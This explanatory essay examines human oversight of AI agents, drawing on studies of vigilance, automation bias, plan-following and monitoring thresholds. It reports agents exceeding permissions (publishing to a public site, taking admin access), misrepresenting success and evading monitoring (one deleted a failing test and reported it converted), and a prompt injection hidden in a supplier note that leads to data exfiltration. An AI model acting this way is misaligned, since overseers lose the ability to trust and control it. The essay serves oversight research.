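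The engineer also decides how to check that the job is done. If the only test is that fifty sample refunds go through, an upgrade that fails on foreign-currency refunds could pass. It is safer to base the test on the job's aim and hide some of the test cases from the agent.

Finally, the agent proposes a plan. The engineer checks it for missing steps, for choices the instructions didn't cover, and for what the agent will do if a step fails.

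Passi and Singh call this advance work steering and point out that it is demanding however the user does it. If the user gives too little guidance, the agent may misread the goal or ignore a constraint, but giving too much means having to spell out every important detail.

### What a clear goal leaves open

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. The gap can open when the agent turns the goal into a plan, for instance if it misreads what the user meant. It can also open when the agent carries out the plan, perhaps because a tool fails or the agent loses track of an earlier decision. Passi and Singh trace both problems to the user handing over discretion, meaning the judgment about how to do the job, along with the action itself. They expect better agents to fail less often, but never to close the gap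 completely.

Even a clear goal leaves gaps. Suppose the engineer writes that every refund requested before the switch must reach the customer. When the agent is ready to switch, 300 refunds are pending. It could pay them all immediately through the old software, skipping the overnight fraud check. It could hold them until the new software is running, so that some customers wait a week. Or it could ask the customers to enter their card details again, which some would never do. The first two options meet the goal as written, and the agent could argue that the third does too. The options differ in whether the burden falls on the company or its customers, which the engineer never thought to decide.

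Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two such choices by real agents inside the company. An automated check blocked both. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control. Neither request was especially unclear. The upload case also shows why a plan should cover failures, since the dangerous choice came up only after the first method failed. An instruction to stop and ask if the upload failed would have been enough.

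### The wrong beacon at Cali

A machine can also do exactly what its user entered and still go to the wrong place. On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending toward Cali, Colombia, when the controller offered the pilots a straight-in approach to a different runway. They accepted in a four-second exchange and then had to hurry. Their chart marked Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway, with the letter R. According to Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official investigation, one of the pilots selected R in the flight management computer, believing it meant Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 132 miles away. The crew did not know that the database listed Rozo only under its full name.

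The investigators found no recorded loss of function in the computer over its last ten flights. The computer accepted the target and turned the airplane toward it. The airplane flew east for about a minute, still descending, before the crew turned back toward the runway. By then there were mountains between the airplane and the runway. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

American Airlines required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before changing course through the computer. The crew did neither, mainly because of time pressure they had put on themselves, according to Aeronautica Civil. A glance at the map might have been enough to catch the error. When investigators entered R in a simulator, a dashed white line appeared before anyone confirmed the change, pointing off the display to the east-northeast.

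The wrong beacon was one of several causes. According to the report, the crew was also at fault for continuing the approach despite many signs of trouble and for losing track of the terrain. The speedbrakes were still extended when the crew tried to climb away. Earlier, the captain had told the computer to fly direct to Cali, which had the side effect of removing every point along the way from the display, including the one the pilots later spent minutes trying to find.

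An engineer could easily make a similar mistake with two databases both called "refunds", one for testing and one live. If the agent repeated the name back, it would look correct, just as R did to anyone reading the chart. The agent should describe the target in other terms, such as its server, the number of rows, and the date of the latest transaction. Unlike the computer of 1995, a language model might notice that a beacon near Bogotá makes no sense for a landing at Cali. But it might also guess what the user meant and carry on without asking, so that nobody would have checked the target.

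### What developers do in advance

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, nearly all of them several times a week. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work:

| Form | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Listing things the agent may never delete |
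| Co-planning | Before the agent starts on the task | Drafting and revising a plan with the agent |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Glancing at the log, stopping a run |
| Post hoc review | Afterward | Reading the changed code, running tests |

Half of the oversight functions on the list happen before the agent does any work. For a priori control, one developer maintained a file of basic instructions about the codebase and considered it the most important asset in the setup. Others spent little time on this, including one who used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives.

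In co-planning, developers split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. If an agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer would write the few central lines of code himself and give them to the agent. The developers hoped this would save effort later, because someone has to review the work again every time an agent corrects it.

They found it difficult to judge how much detail to give. One developer imagined asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might build exactly that, whereas an experienced programmer would realize that the program also needs to know how long the stop will last.

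Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe a shortcut, which they link to five of the developers. These five treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, so they could check the plan instead of the much longer code. One said he just looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. This is fairly safe when the job is small, but much riskier if the agent works through the night. In production software, the developers in the study mostly delegated tasks that took an agent a minute or less. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

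### Whether agents keep to their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested the assumption behind this shortcut. They had three mid-sized open models write a plan and then work through tasks one action at a time. The models could see the plan but were not forced to follow it. A program then checked whether each run included all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

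On three of the four sets of tasks, between 12% and 45% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model and the kind of task. (The paper's abstract gives 22% as the lower end, but its detailed results for software repairs go down to 12%.) On the fourth set, which involved using websites, 42% to 68% did. Runs kept to longer plans less often. When one model repaired software, it kept to 22% of its plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with eight to ten.

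An agent can have a good reason to depart from a plan, such as finding out along the way that a step is pointless. It is also hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed only modestly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checking program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

More worrying for anyone who reviews plans, the plans that looked good hardly did better than the others. Oota and colleagues had an AI model score plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's score and the success of the run never exceeded 0.18. This doesn't show that human review is useless, because the judge was a model and most of the average scores were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with success. Still, it suggests that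 a reviewer should look for specific faults instead of asking whether the plan seems sensible.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software, usually with instructions from people to find the fault, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. Some models followed the order closely, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the fault. Agents tended to solve more problems when they followed the plan, but a poor plan was worse than none. Adding reasonable-sounding steps early on could also make results worse, so a longer specification isn't automatically better.

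Both studies used models well below the strongest available in late 2026, and those stronger models may follow plans more reliably. The studies also tested remedies that don't depend on better models. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and improved results. Oota and colleagues made plans binding by having the software that runs the agent hand out the steps in order. With one model, the success rate on software repairs rose from 36% to 44%. An engineer who relies on having read the plan should probably ask for something like this, or at least for a list of every departure from the plan.

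### Rejected plans and rejected prompts

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts.

One explanation is that reviewing a plan makes better use of a person's attention than approving each command. Suppose the engineer spends ten minutes on the plan for the payment upgrade. They can ask whether the refunds table needs to change at all, and if it doesn't, the agent can skip all the work related to that change. In the same ten minutes they could approve 200 prompts at three seconds each, but they would see only the individual commands and not the design behind them. The engineer also sees the plan before much work has been done, so an objection wastes little of it.

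The two rates don't establish this, however. People may ask for plans mainly on difficult jobs, where there is more to object to. Rejecting a plan can also be a normal part of drafting it. The developers in the interviews went back and forth with their agents, asking, for example, why the code needed two classes, so a single job might produce several rejections. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, and if 3% of them were harmful, a perfect checker would reject only that 3%.

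A rejection rate also combines hits with false alarms, so it doesn't measure how well someone tells good plans from bad ones. Suppose 30% of plans are bad. A user who rejects 80% of the bad plans and 21% of the good ones rejects about 39% overall, with a d′ of about 1.6. A user who rejects 39% of plans at random has a d′ of zero and lets 61% of the bad plans through, but the two users would look identical in Anthropic's figures.

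In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, which is some direct evidence that people judge prompts poorly. The company reports no matching experiment for plans. It would be simple to run one by adding a serious flaw to some plans, such as a step that deletes the only backup, and counting how many users object. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, which is encouraging, but without such an experiment we don't know whether they find the flaws.

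### Whether people can delegate goals

Setting a goal for an agent involves two jobs. One is choosing ends, meaning which results matter and what losses are acceptable in getting them. The other is drafting a specification that turns those ends into constraints, permissions and tests. This is partly why it is too strong to say that goals are the one thing people cannot delegate.

Who should draft the specification depends on who does it better, and people already share the work with agents. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he writes specifications, has an agent research the issue, questions it until he has enough context, and then has a final agent write the prompt that starts the coding agent. An agent may well do this better than the engineer alone, because it can read all forty files and notice that some customers have refunds pending in a currency that the new software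 rounds differently. But the interviews did not compare specifications written with and without such help. A company could run a comparison on old projects that went wrong. Engineers and agents would each write a specification from the original request, and the company would count how many of the known failures each specification would have prevented.

Choosing goals is harder to hand over, but people do delegate it to each other. Owners let a manager set the year's targets, and the manager could let an agent set weekly targets for refund speed. The owners keep the power to change the targets or take the job back. An agent might predict the manager's choices more accurately than a colleague could, and for small choices a good prediction is probably enough. But when a choice imposes a serious loss on somebody, as with suspending sales, a person has to answer for it. So people should make the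 choices that impose serious losses, and agents can make the rest as long as people can revise them.

In practice the two jobs are difficult to separate, because specifications contain many choices about ends. "Refunds complete within three days in 95% of cases" looks technical, but it includes a decision that one customer in twenty may wait longer. If two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the number, it is a choice of ends. The agent should list such choices separately, with the alternatives, so that the engineer doesn't miss them when skimming a long document.

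A further objection is that even this gives people less control than it seems to. If the agent suggests the aims, the limits and the alternatives, people may come to want whatever it suggests, and their approval becomes a formality. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using an AI agent as a daily assistant, gives this objection some support. It warns that plausible plans may lead users to trust them wrongly, and that participants may easily have overlooked wrong steps that looked convincing. The interviews with developers also support the objection. One developer said she usually has to trust the model when it uses a library she doesn't know.

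This evidence is more about how people pursue their goals than about which goals they choose. The developer accepted a way of using a library, but nothing suggests that she now wants a different product. Users also reject 39% of plans, which is weak evidence that people don't simply take what they are offered, although someone can reject a plan and still accept its framing. For example, the engineer might argue for an hour about how to restructure the refunds table without asking whether to restructure it.

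An agent's influence on what people want becomes a problem when they see no alternatives or can't tell afterward which ideas were theirs. Influence alone isn't a problem, because colleagues and consultants also shape what people want, and we still consider a manager who took advice to have made the decision. As a simple precaution, the engineer can write down the aim and the unacceptable outcomes before opening the agent's proposal, then compare them with the final specification. The comparison may show that the engineer learned something, such as the need for a new rule about foreign-currency refunds after the agent found a rounding error. It may also reveal choices the agent made for the engineer, such as changing a three-day limit to five days when nobody remembers choosing that.

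## Watching for anomalies while the agent works

Once the upgrade begins, the engineer can compare the agent's work with the written aim and list of limits. Suppose about 1 refund in 200 normally fails, usually because a customer has closed an account, but an hour into the release, 6 of the last 200 have failed. To notice this, the engineer has to know the usual rate and be watching refunds at the time. They then have to decide whether the cause is the new code or a problem at a bank, and raise the alarm before thousands more customers request refunds.

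Normal behavior is hard to define for an AI agent. A pilot can see when an autopilot drifts from its set altitude, but an agent changing forty files has many acceptable ways to do it. If it opens the customer table, it may be checking a date format or about to copy the data somewhere it shouldn't.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the values it passes to them, its changing plans and its exchanges with other agents. Agents produce all this faster than people can review it, and parts of the record can change or disappear. The written reasoning also may not reflect what drove an action. This position paper reports no experiment of its own, but it draws on a long line of research into how well people monitor machines.

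### Two hours in front of a clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a blank clock face with one pointer, which moved a step each second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. The session lasted two hours.

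In his 1948 results, participants caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 74% in the second. The rate barely changed after that, ending at 72%. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for the whole session without making mistakes.

Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement. According to *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, they usually study it with tasks that last from 40 minutes to several hours, in which people look for rare, critical events in a repetitive stream. People get slower as well as less accurate. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, describes an early study in which response times rose over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. A person monitoring an agent overnight would have to watch for several times as long.

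Psychologists disagree about the cause. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. People rate the workload of these tasks as high and feel more stressed afterward than before. Blood flow in the brain and the detection rate both decline during the watch, but blood flow stays level in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect.

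The opposing view is that the task is too dull, so people respond automatically and their minds wander. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes both views and cites an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people had to remember locations, which favors the overload account. The disagreement matters in practice because a second task might help a bored supervisor but would make an exhausted one perform worse. Reading an agent's log could easily be both dull and tiring, since most lines don't matter, but the reader may need to remember something from half an hour ago to see why the current command is wrong.

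Some researchers doubt that these findings reveal much about real jobs. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that experimenters partly create the decrement by making people stare at a tedious display they didn't choose and can't leave. The double jump on Mackworth's clock was also over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments were typically brief, whereas a radiologist's image stays up until the radiologist moves on.

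An agent's log also mostly remains available. An engineer who stops paying attention for five minutes can scroll back and find what they missed, but they find it late. The delay is harmless if the agent is renaming variables, but not if it is emptying a table. Mackworth's result therefore seems more relevant to people who must react while something is happening than to people who read the log at their own pace.

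### Missing what rarely appears

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they can take their time. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures made to resemble X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later studies that found the same pattern with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

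Searchers who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some missed targets to a habit of responding "absent", and reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that searchers could still tell targets from clutter about as well as before (their d′ changed little), but needed more evidence before reporting a target.

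This is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was to insert bursts of pictures in which targets were common and tell people whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still calls the effect stubborn.

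The same work on individual differences reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The second figure comes from undercover tests in which inspectors tried to get banned items past the screeners, so the rarity of banned items can't fully explain it.

The percentages can't be carried over directly from pictures of suitcases to logs of commands. But an engineer who has read 500 harmless commands will reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the engineer will see harmful actions a tenth as often as the people who missed 30% of the tools saw tools.

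### When the machine usually works

The participants in the studies so far had to find the signals without help. But an AI agent often checks its own work and catches most of its mistakes, so its supervisor only has to find the rest.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this arrangement in 1993 with a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were also supposed to catch the faults it missed. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

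Participants caught about 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants watched only the gauges and caught the faults very well regardless of the system's reliability. Those in the first experiment could presumably have seen the faults too, but had stopped looking.

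Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling every such miss complacency. Someone who checks the gauges as often as the failure rate justifies will still miss a few failures by looking elsewhere at the wrong moment. To show complacency, a researcher has to measure how often people look. Likewise, if an engineer glances at a reliable agent twice an hour and misses a fault, it is fair to ask whether the company wanted them to look more often.

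Many people who supervise agents have other work to do, like the participants in the first experiment. Someone hired only to watch wouldn't have that distraction. However, the 1993 sessions lasted only half an hour, and someone who watches all day would face the same decline in attention as the participants in Mackworth's clock test.

Research on overseeing AI agents has so far relied mostly on interviews, usage data and older work on automation, rather than tests of how many planted faults supervisors still catch in the third hour. The usage data shows people moving from approving actions to monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with agents. *measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions at first and in more than 40% once they were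 experienced. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns, up from 5%.

This is some evidence that experienced users don't just stop paying attention. It doesn't show that they catch more faults, because people also interrupt an agent when they change their minds, and unnoticed faults don't lead to interruptions.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the vehicle with one employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the employee's job in detail.

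She had to watch both the road and the driving system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had to note anything unusual on a tablet and take control in an emergency. Uber allowed operators up to ten hours of driving time, with a break after at most four and a half. She had already completed this route 73 times with the vehicle driving itself.

When it crashed, the vehicle had been on public roads for 39 minutes and had driven itself for the last 19. While it was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

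The vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about a second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding.

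The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency. It cited two further factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

The operator's inattention looks more like what the 1993 experiment found than like Mackworth's decrement. The vehicle had driven the route many times without needing her. She hadn't slowly worn out that evening, since her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came on the first loop of the route, some 23 minutes before the crash.

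The job was probably part of the problem, and not only her carelessness, because many operators broke the same clear rule against using a phone. Uber had caught 18 of them in the ten months or so before the crash, even though supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras inside the vehicles. The NTSB cited decades of research on monitoring automation and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task".

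Uber had also removed other safeguards. A second employee used to sit in the passenger seat and take notes, but in the autumn before the crash Uber gave that work to the driver so that it could run more vehicles. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking on, the vehicle avoided Herzberg in 17. After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee and Volvo's braking. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

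An engineer watching a software agent rarely has to react within two seconds, but a company can still repeat the mistake behind the braking delay. The software was allowed to delay acting because a person was expected to step in, but the person had stopped watching because the software seemed to work well. If a company makes an agent's automatic checks lenient because it expects an engineer to notice problems, it should test whether the engineer does.

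### Letting software watch first

The usual alternative is for a monitoring program to screen every action while people judge only the ones it flags. This suits AI agents well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents leave extensive records, which can make their work easier to check than a person's. Most people would object to having every keystroke watched all day, but that problem doesn't arise with agents, and a program can read every line of their records.

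The difficulty is again false alarms. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions in a week, of which 10 are harmful. The program catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

- Harmful actions flagged: 90% of 10 = 9
- Harmless actions flagged: 2% of 9,990 ≈ 200
- Share of flags that are harmful: 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4%

This is a good program, with a d′ of about 3.3, but its reviewer must check about 23 flags for each one that matters. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 96% of the time. At three minutes each, checking all 209 flags takes more than ten hours.

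The program makes the search much easier by raising harmful actions from 0.1% to 4% of what the reviewer sees, but they are still rare. If the reviewer misses a fifth of them, a guess between the miss rates Wolfe found when targets were 1% and 10% of items, about two of the nine harmful actions the program flagged get through. The program and the reviewer together then stop about seven harmful actions in ten, although the company might be telling people that its monitor catches 90%.

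Reviewers may also adjust to the false alarms. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that many people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A reviewer who did that here would take only about nine of the 209 flags seriously, and those might not be the true ones. Computer security teams already work under these conditions. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes analysts who must investigate large numbers of mostly false alerts one by one.

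One response is to raise the program's threshold so that it flags less. The table uses the earlier bell-curve model to compare this with the original setting and with a better program.

| Monitoring program | Total flags | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 209 | 9 | 1 |
| Same program, higher threshold | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Better program (d′ of 4.4) | 18 | 9 | 1 |

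With the higher threshold, the program misses three more harmful actions, but the reviewer has less than an hour of work and 40% of the flags are real. If a tired reviewer would have missed two or three of the nine harmful actions flagged at the lower threshold anyway, the company loses little and saves most of a working day. This holds only if reviewers are that unreliable, which the company can check by planting a few harmful actions in the queue. A more accurate program would be the best option, but for half its flags to be real while it still catches nine in ten harmful actions, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

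The base rate matters here too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had actually deleted one that it couldn't get to work. If the same program screened 10,000 sessions and 200 of them had such a problem, it would flag 180 of these and 196 harmless ones, so almost half the flags would be real. It might therefore make sense to have people review sessions flagged for false reports of success, but to use a much higher threshold, or an automatic block, for rarer dangers.

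### Measuring whether anyone is watching

Chan and colleagues separate how much oversight a company needs, how much it could provide, and how much it actually achieves. They call the difference between needed and achieved oversight the oversight gap. A company can have this gap even when it has the means to oversee its operators. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but its supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

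Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, proposes that AI companies track how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee what AI agents do. The oversight measurement concerns Anthropic's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems. The company included a snapshot of its own figures and said it would embed outside evaluators from several organizations to monitor the measures and report incidents, with access comparable to what its internal risk teams have.

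Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic included agents in its metrics because an agent can hand out dozens of tasks to other agents, and the company wants to see whether AI is moving from collaborating with people to leading the work. The announcement came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. An agreement to do so would need figures that outsiders can trust, so the evaluators may matter more than any single number.

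The most useful number to track for human monitoring is probably the share of real problems that people catch. The share of agent actions that a program screens might be 100% while nobody reads the flags. The time between a flag and a person's response is more informative, but a quick response may only be a quick dismissal. Chan and colleagues propose retrospectives on how effective oversight has been, and rate these as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Retrospectives miss any problem that nobody ever found, so a company would also need to plant faults to estimate the share caught.

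### What is left for people to detect

Even if software does all the watching, someone has to decide what counts as abnormal. When the agent starts rewriting the sales tax code, it may be straying from its task or fixing something that the new payment software would break, and the log could look the same either way. Whether to flag the change depends on what the company wanted from the upgrade and how much it minds surprises in its tax calculations. The company should also choose the threshold for flagging, because that choice trades reviewers' time against harm to customers.

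People are also supposed to recognize kinds of failure that nobody listed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that there will be some, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. A fixed rule, such as "flag any command that deletes a backup", covers only what its writer thought of.

The evidence that people fill this gap is weaker than one might hope. *How did I miss that?* studied a laboratory version of a known problem in radiology, in which a doctor looking for one condition misses signs of another. Participants searched for specific objects and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were rarer than the specific objects, participants missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific objects. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. A person watching an agent for "anything odd"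 is searching for an even broader category, and new kinds of failure are rare almost by definition.

Monitoring programs are no longer limited to fixed rules, because a company can ask a language model to flag anything a customer or manager would object to, including things nobody described in advance. The clearest advantage humans have is probably still their unwritten knowledge. For instance, they may know that the finance team closes its books on the last afternoon of the month, when an ordinary database update would be a serious mistake.

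This suggests having people review unusual sessions instead of watching the log. The program could collect the twenty strangest sessions of the week, whether or not they broke a rule, and an engineer could spend an hour working out what happened in each. Strange cases would be common among the sessions the engineer saw, the engineer could take their time, and any new kind of failure they found could become a rule for the program. This review won't catch a particular failure while it is happening. In the earlier example, the program missed one harmful action among the 9,791 actions it didn't flag, and a random sample of 100 of those would include it about 1% of the time.

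A company can test how well its engineers notice unexpected failures by again planting faults in old logs, this time using kinds of faults that the monitoring program's developers haven't seen. If the engineers find failures that the program misses, they should keep the job. Otherwise, the company should stop relying on them to notice the unexpected, though they would still decide what the program should treat as abnormal.

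## Authorizing individual actions

An engineer who follows the log sees a harmful command only after the agent has run it, which is too late if the command deletes the only backup of the refunds table. With authorization, the engineer decides whether to allow a command before the agent runs it.

### What the prompt shows

Suppose the agent pauses the payment upgrade and shows the engineer one line, a command to run a script named migrate_refunds.py on a server named pay-02. The engineer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and turn off prompts for similar commands. To choose well, they need to know what the script does, whether pay-02 holds live data, how many refunds will change, whether the changes can be reversed, and whether this step is part of the job, but the prompt shows none of this.

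Most approval prompts in commercial products are just a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

An approval takes effect immediately and can cover much more than one command. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. Refusing a command may do less than people expect, because it blocks only that command and the agent may look for another way to reach its goal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and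 colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

Sometimes even a clear command doesn't give a reviewer enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so only a reviewer who knows where the rows came from can tell that the request should be refused.

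To test how much this background helps, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, in one of four versions of the prompt. The d′ values below are calculated from their totals.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 s |
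| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 s |

More information made people better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and also somewhat more inclined to refuse. Most of the improvement came from including the facts. Organizing them around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the results are also consistent with no effect. The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the bare one. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, so a company can't give people full information about each action if they have to approve every one.

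### When the machine recommends a yes

An agent that requests permission is also recommending its own action. Automation bias can then lead a person to follow the agent's wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the agent didn't flag it (an omission error).

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA appears to describe the same experiment. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulation, steering with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing buttons at points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

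The aid gave no message on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of them, while students who had never had one missed 3%. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed it 65% of the time, even though a correct gauge or map was in front of them. The aid still raised their total score from about 84 correct responses to 89, because it was usually right. It is hard to argue people out of automation bias because relying on the machine usually works.

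In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students to verify every instruction all made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error did help with wrong instructions. Students who got the explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six, compared with 3.8 for those who got the usual training.

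Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They attributed it to attention, since people given a recommendation check the underlying information less, or look at it without taking it in. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, although the result with the explanation suggests they can reduce it. Skitka's students had gauges they could trust, but the engineer who sees one line about migrate_refunds.py has nothing comparable without opening the script.

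### A minute to decide

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore thought they were the target. They had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

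Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defense. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly failed, which was a contributory cause. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry also named the criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training. US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

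The crew followed the required procedure, but it gave them little information beyond the software's classification. The one signal that should have contradicted that classification was missing. Someone in that position can do little except confirm the software's classification.

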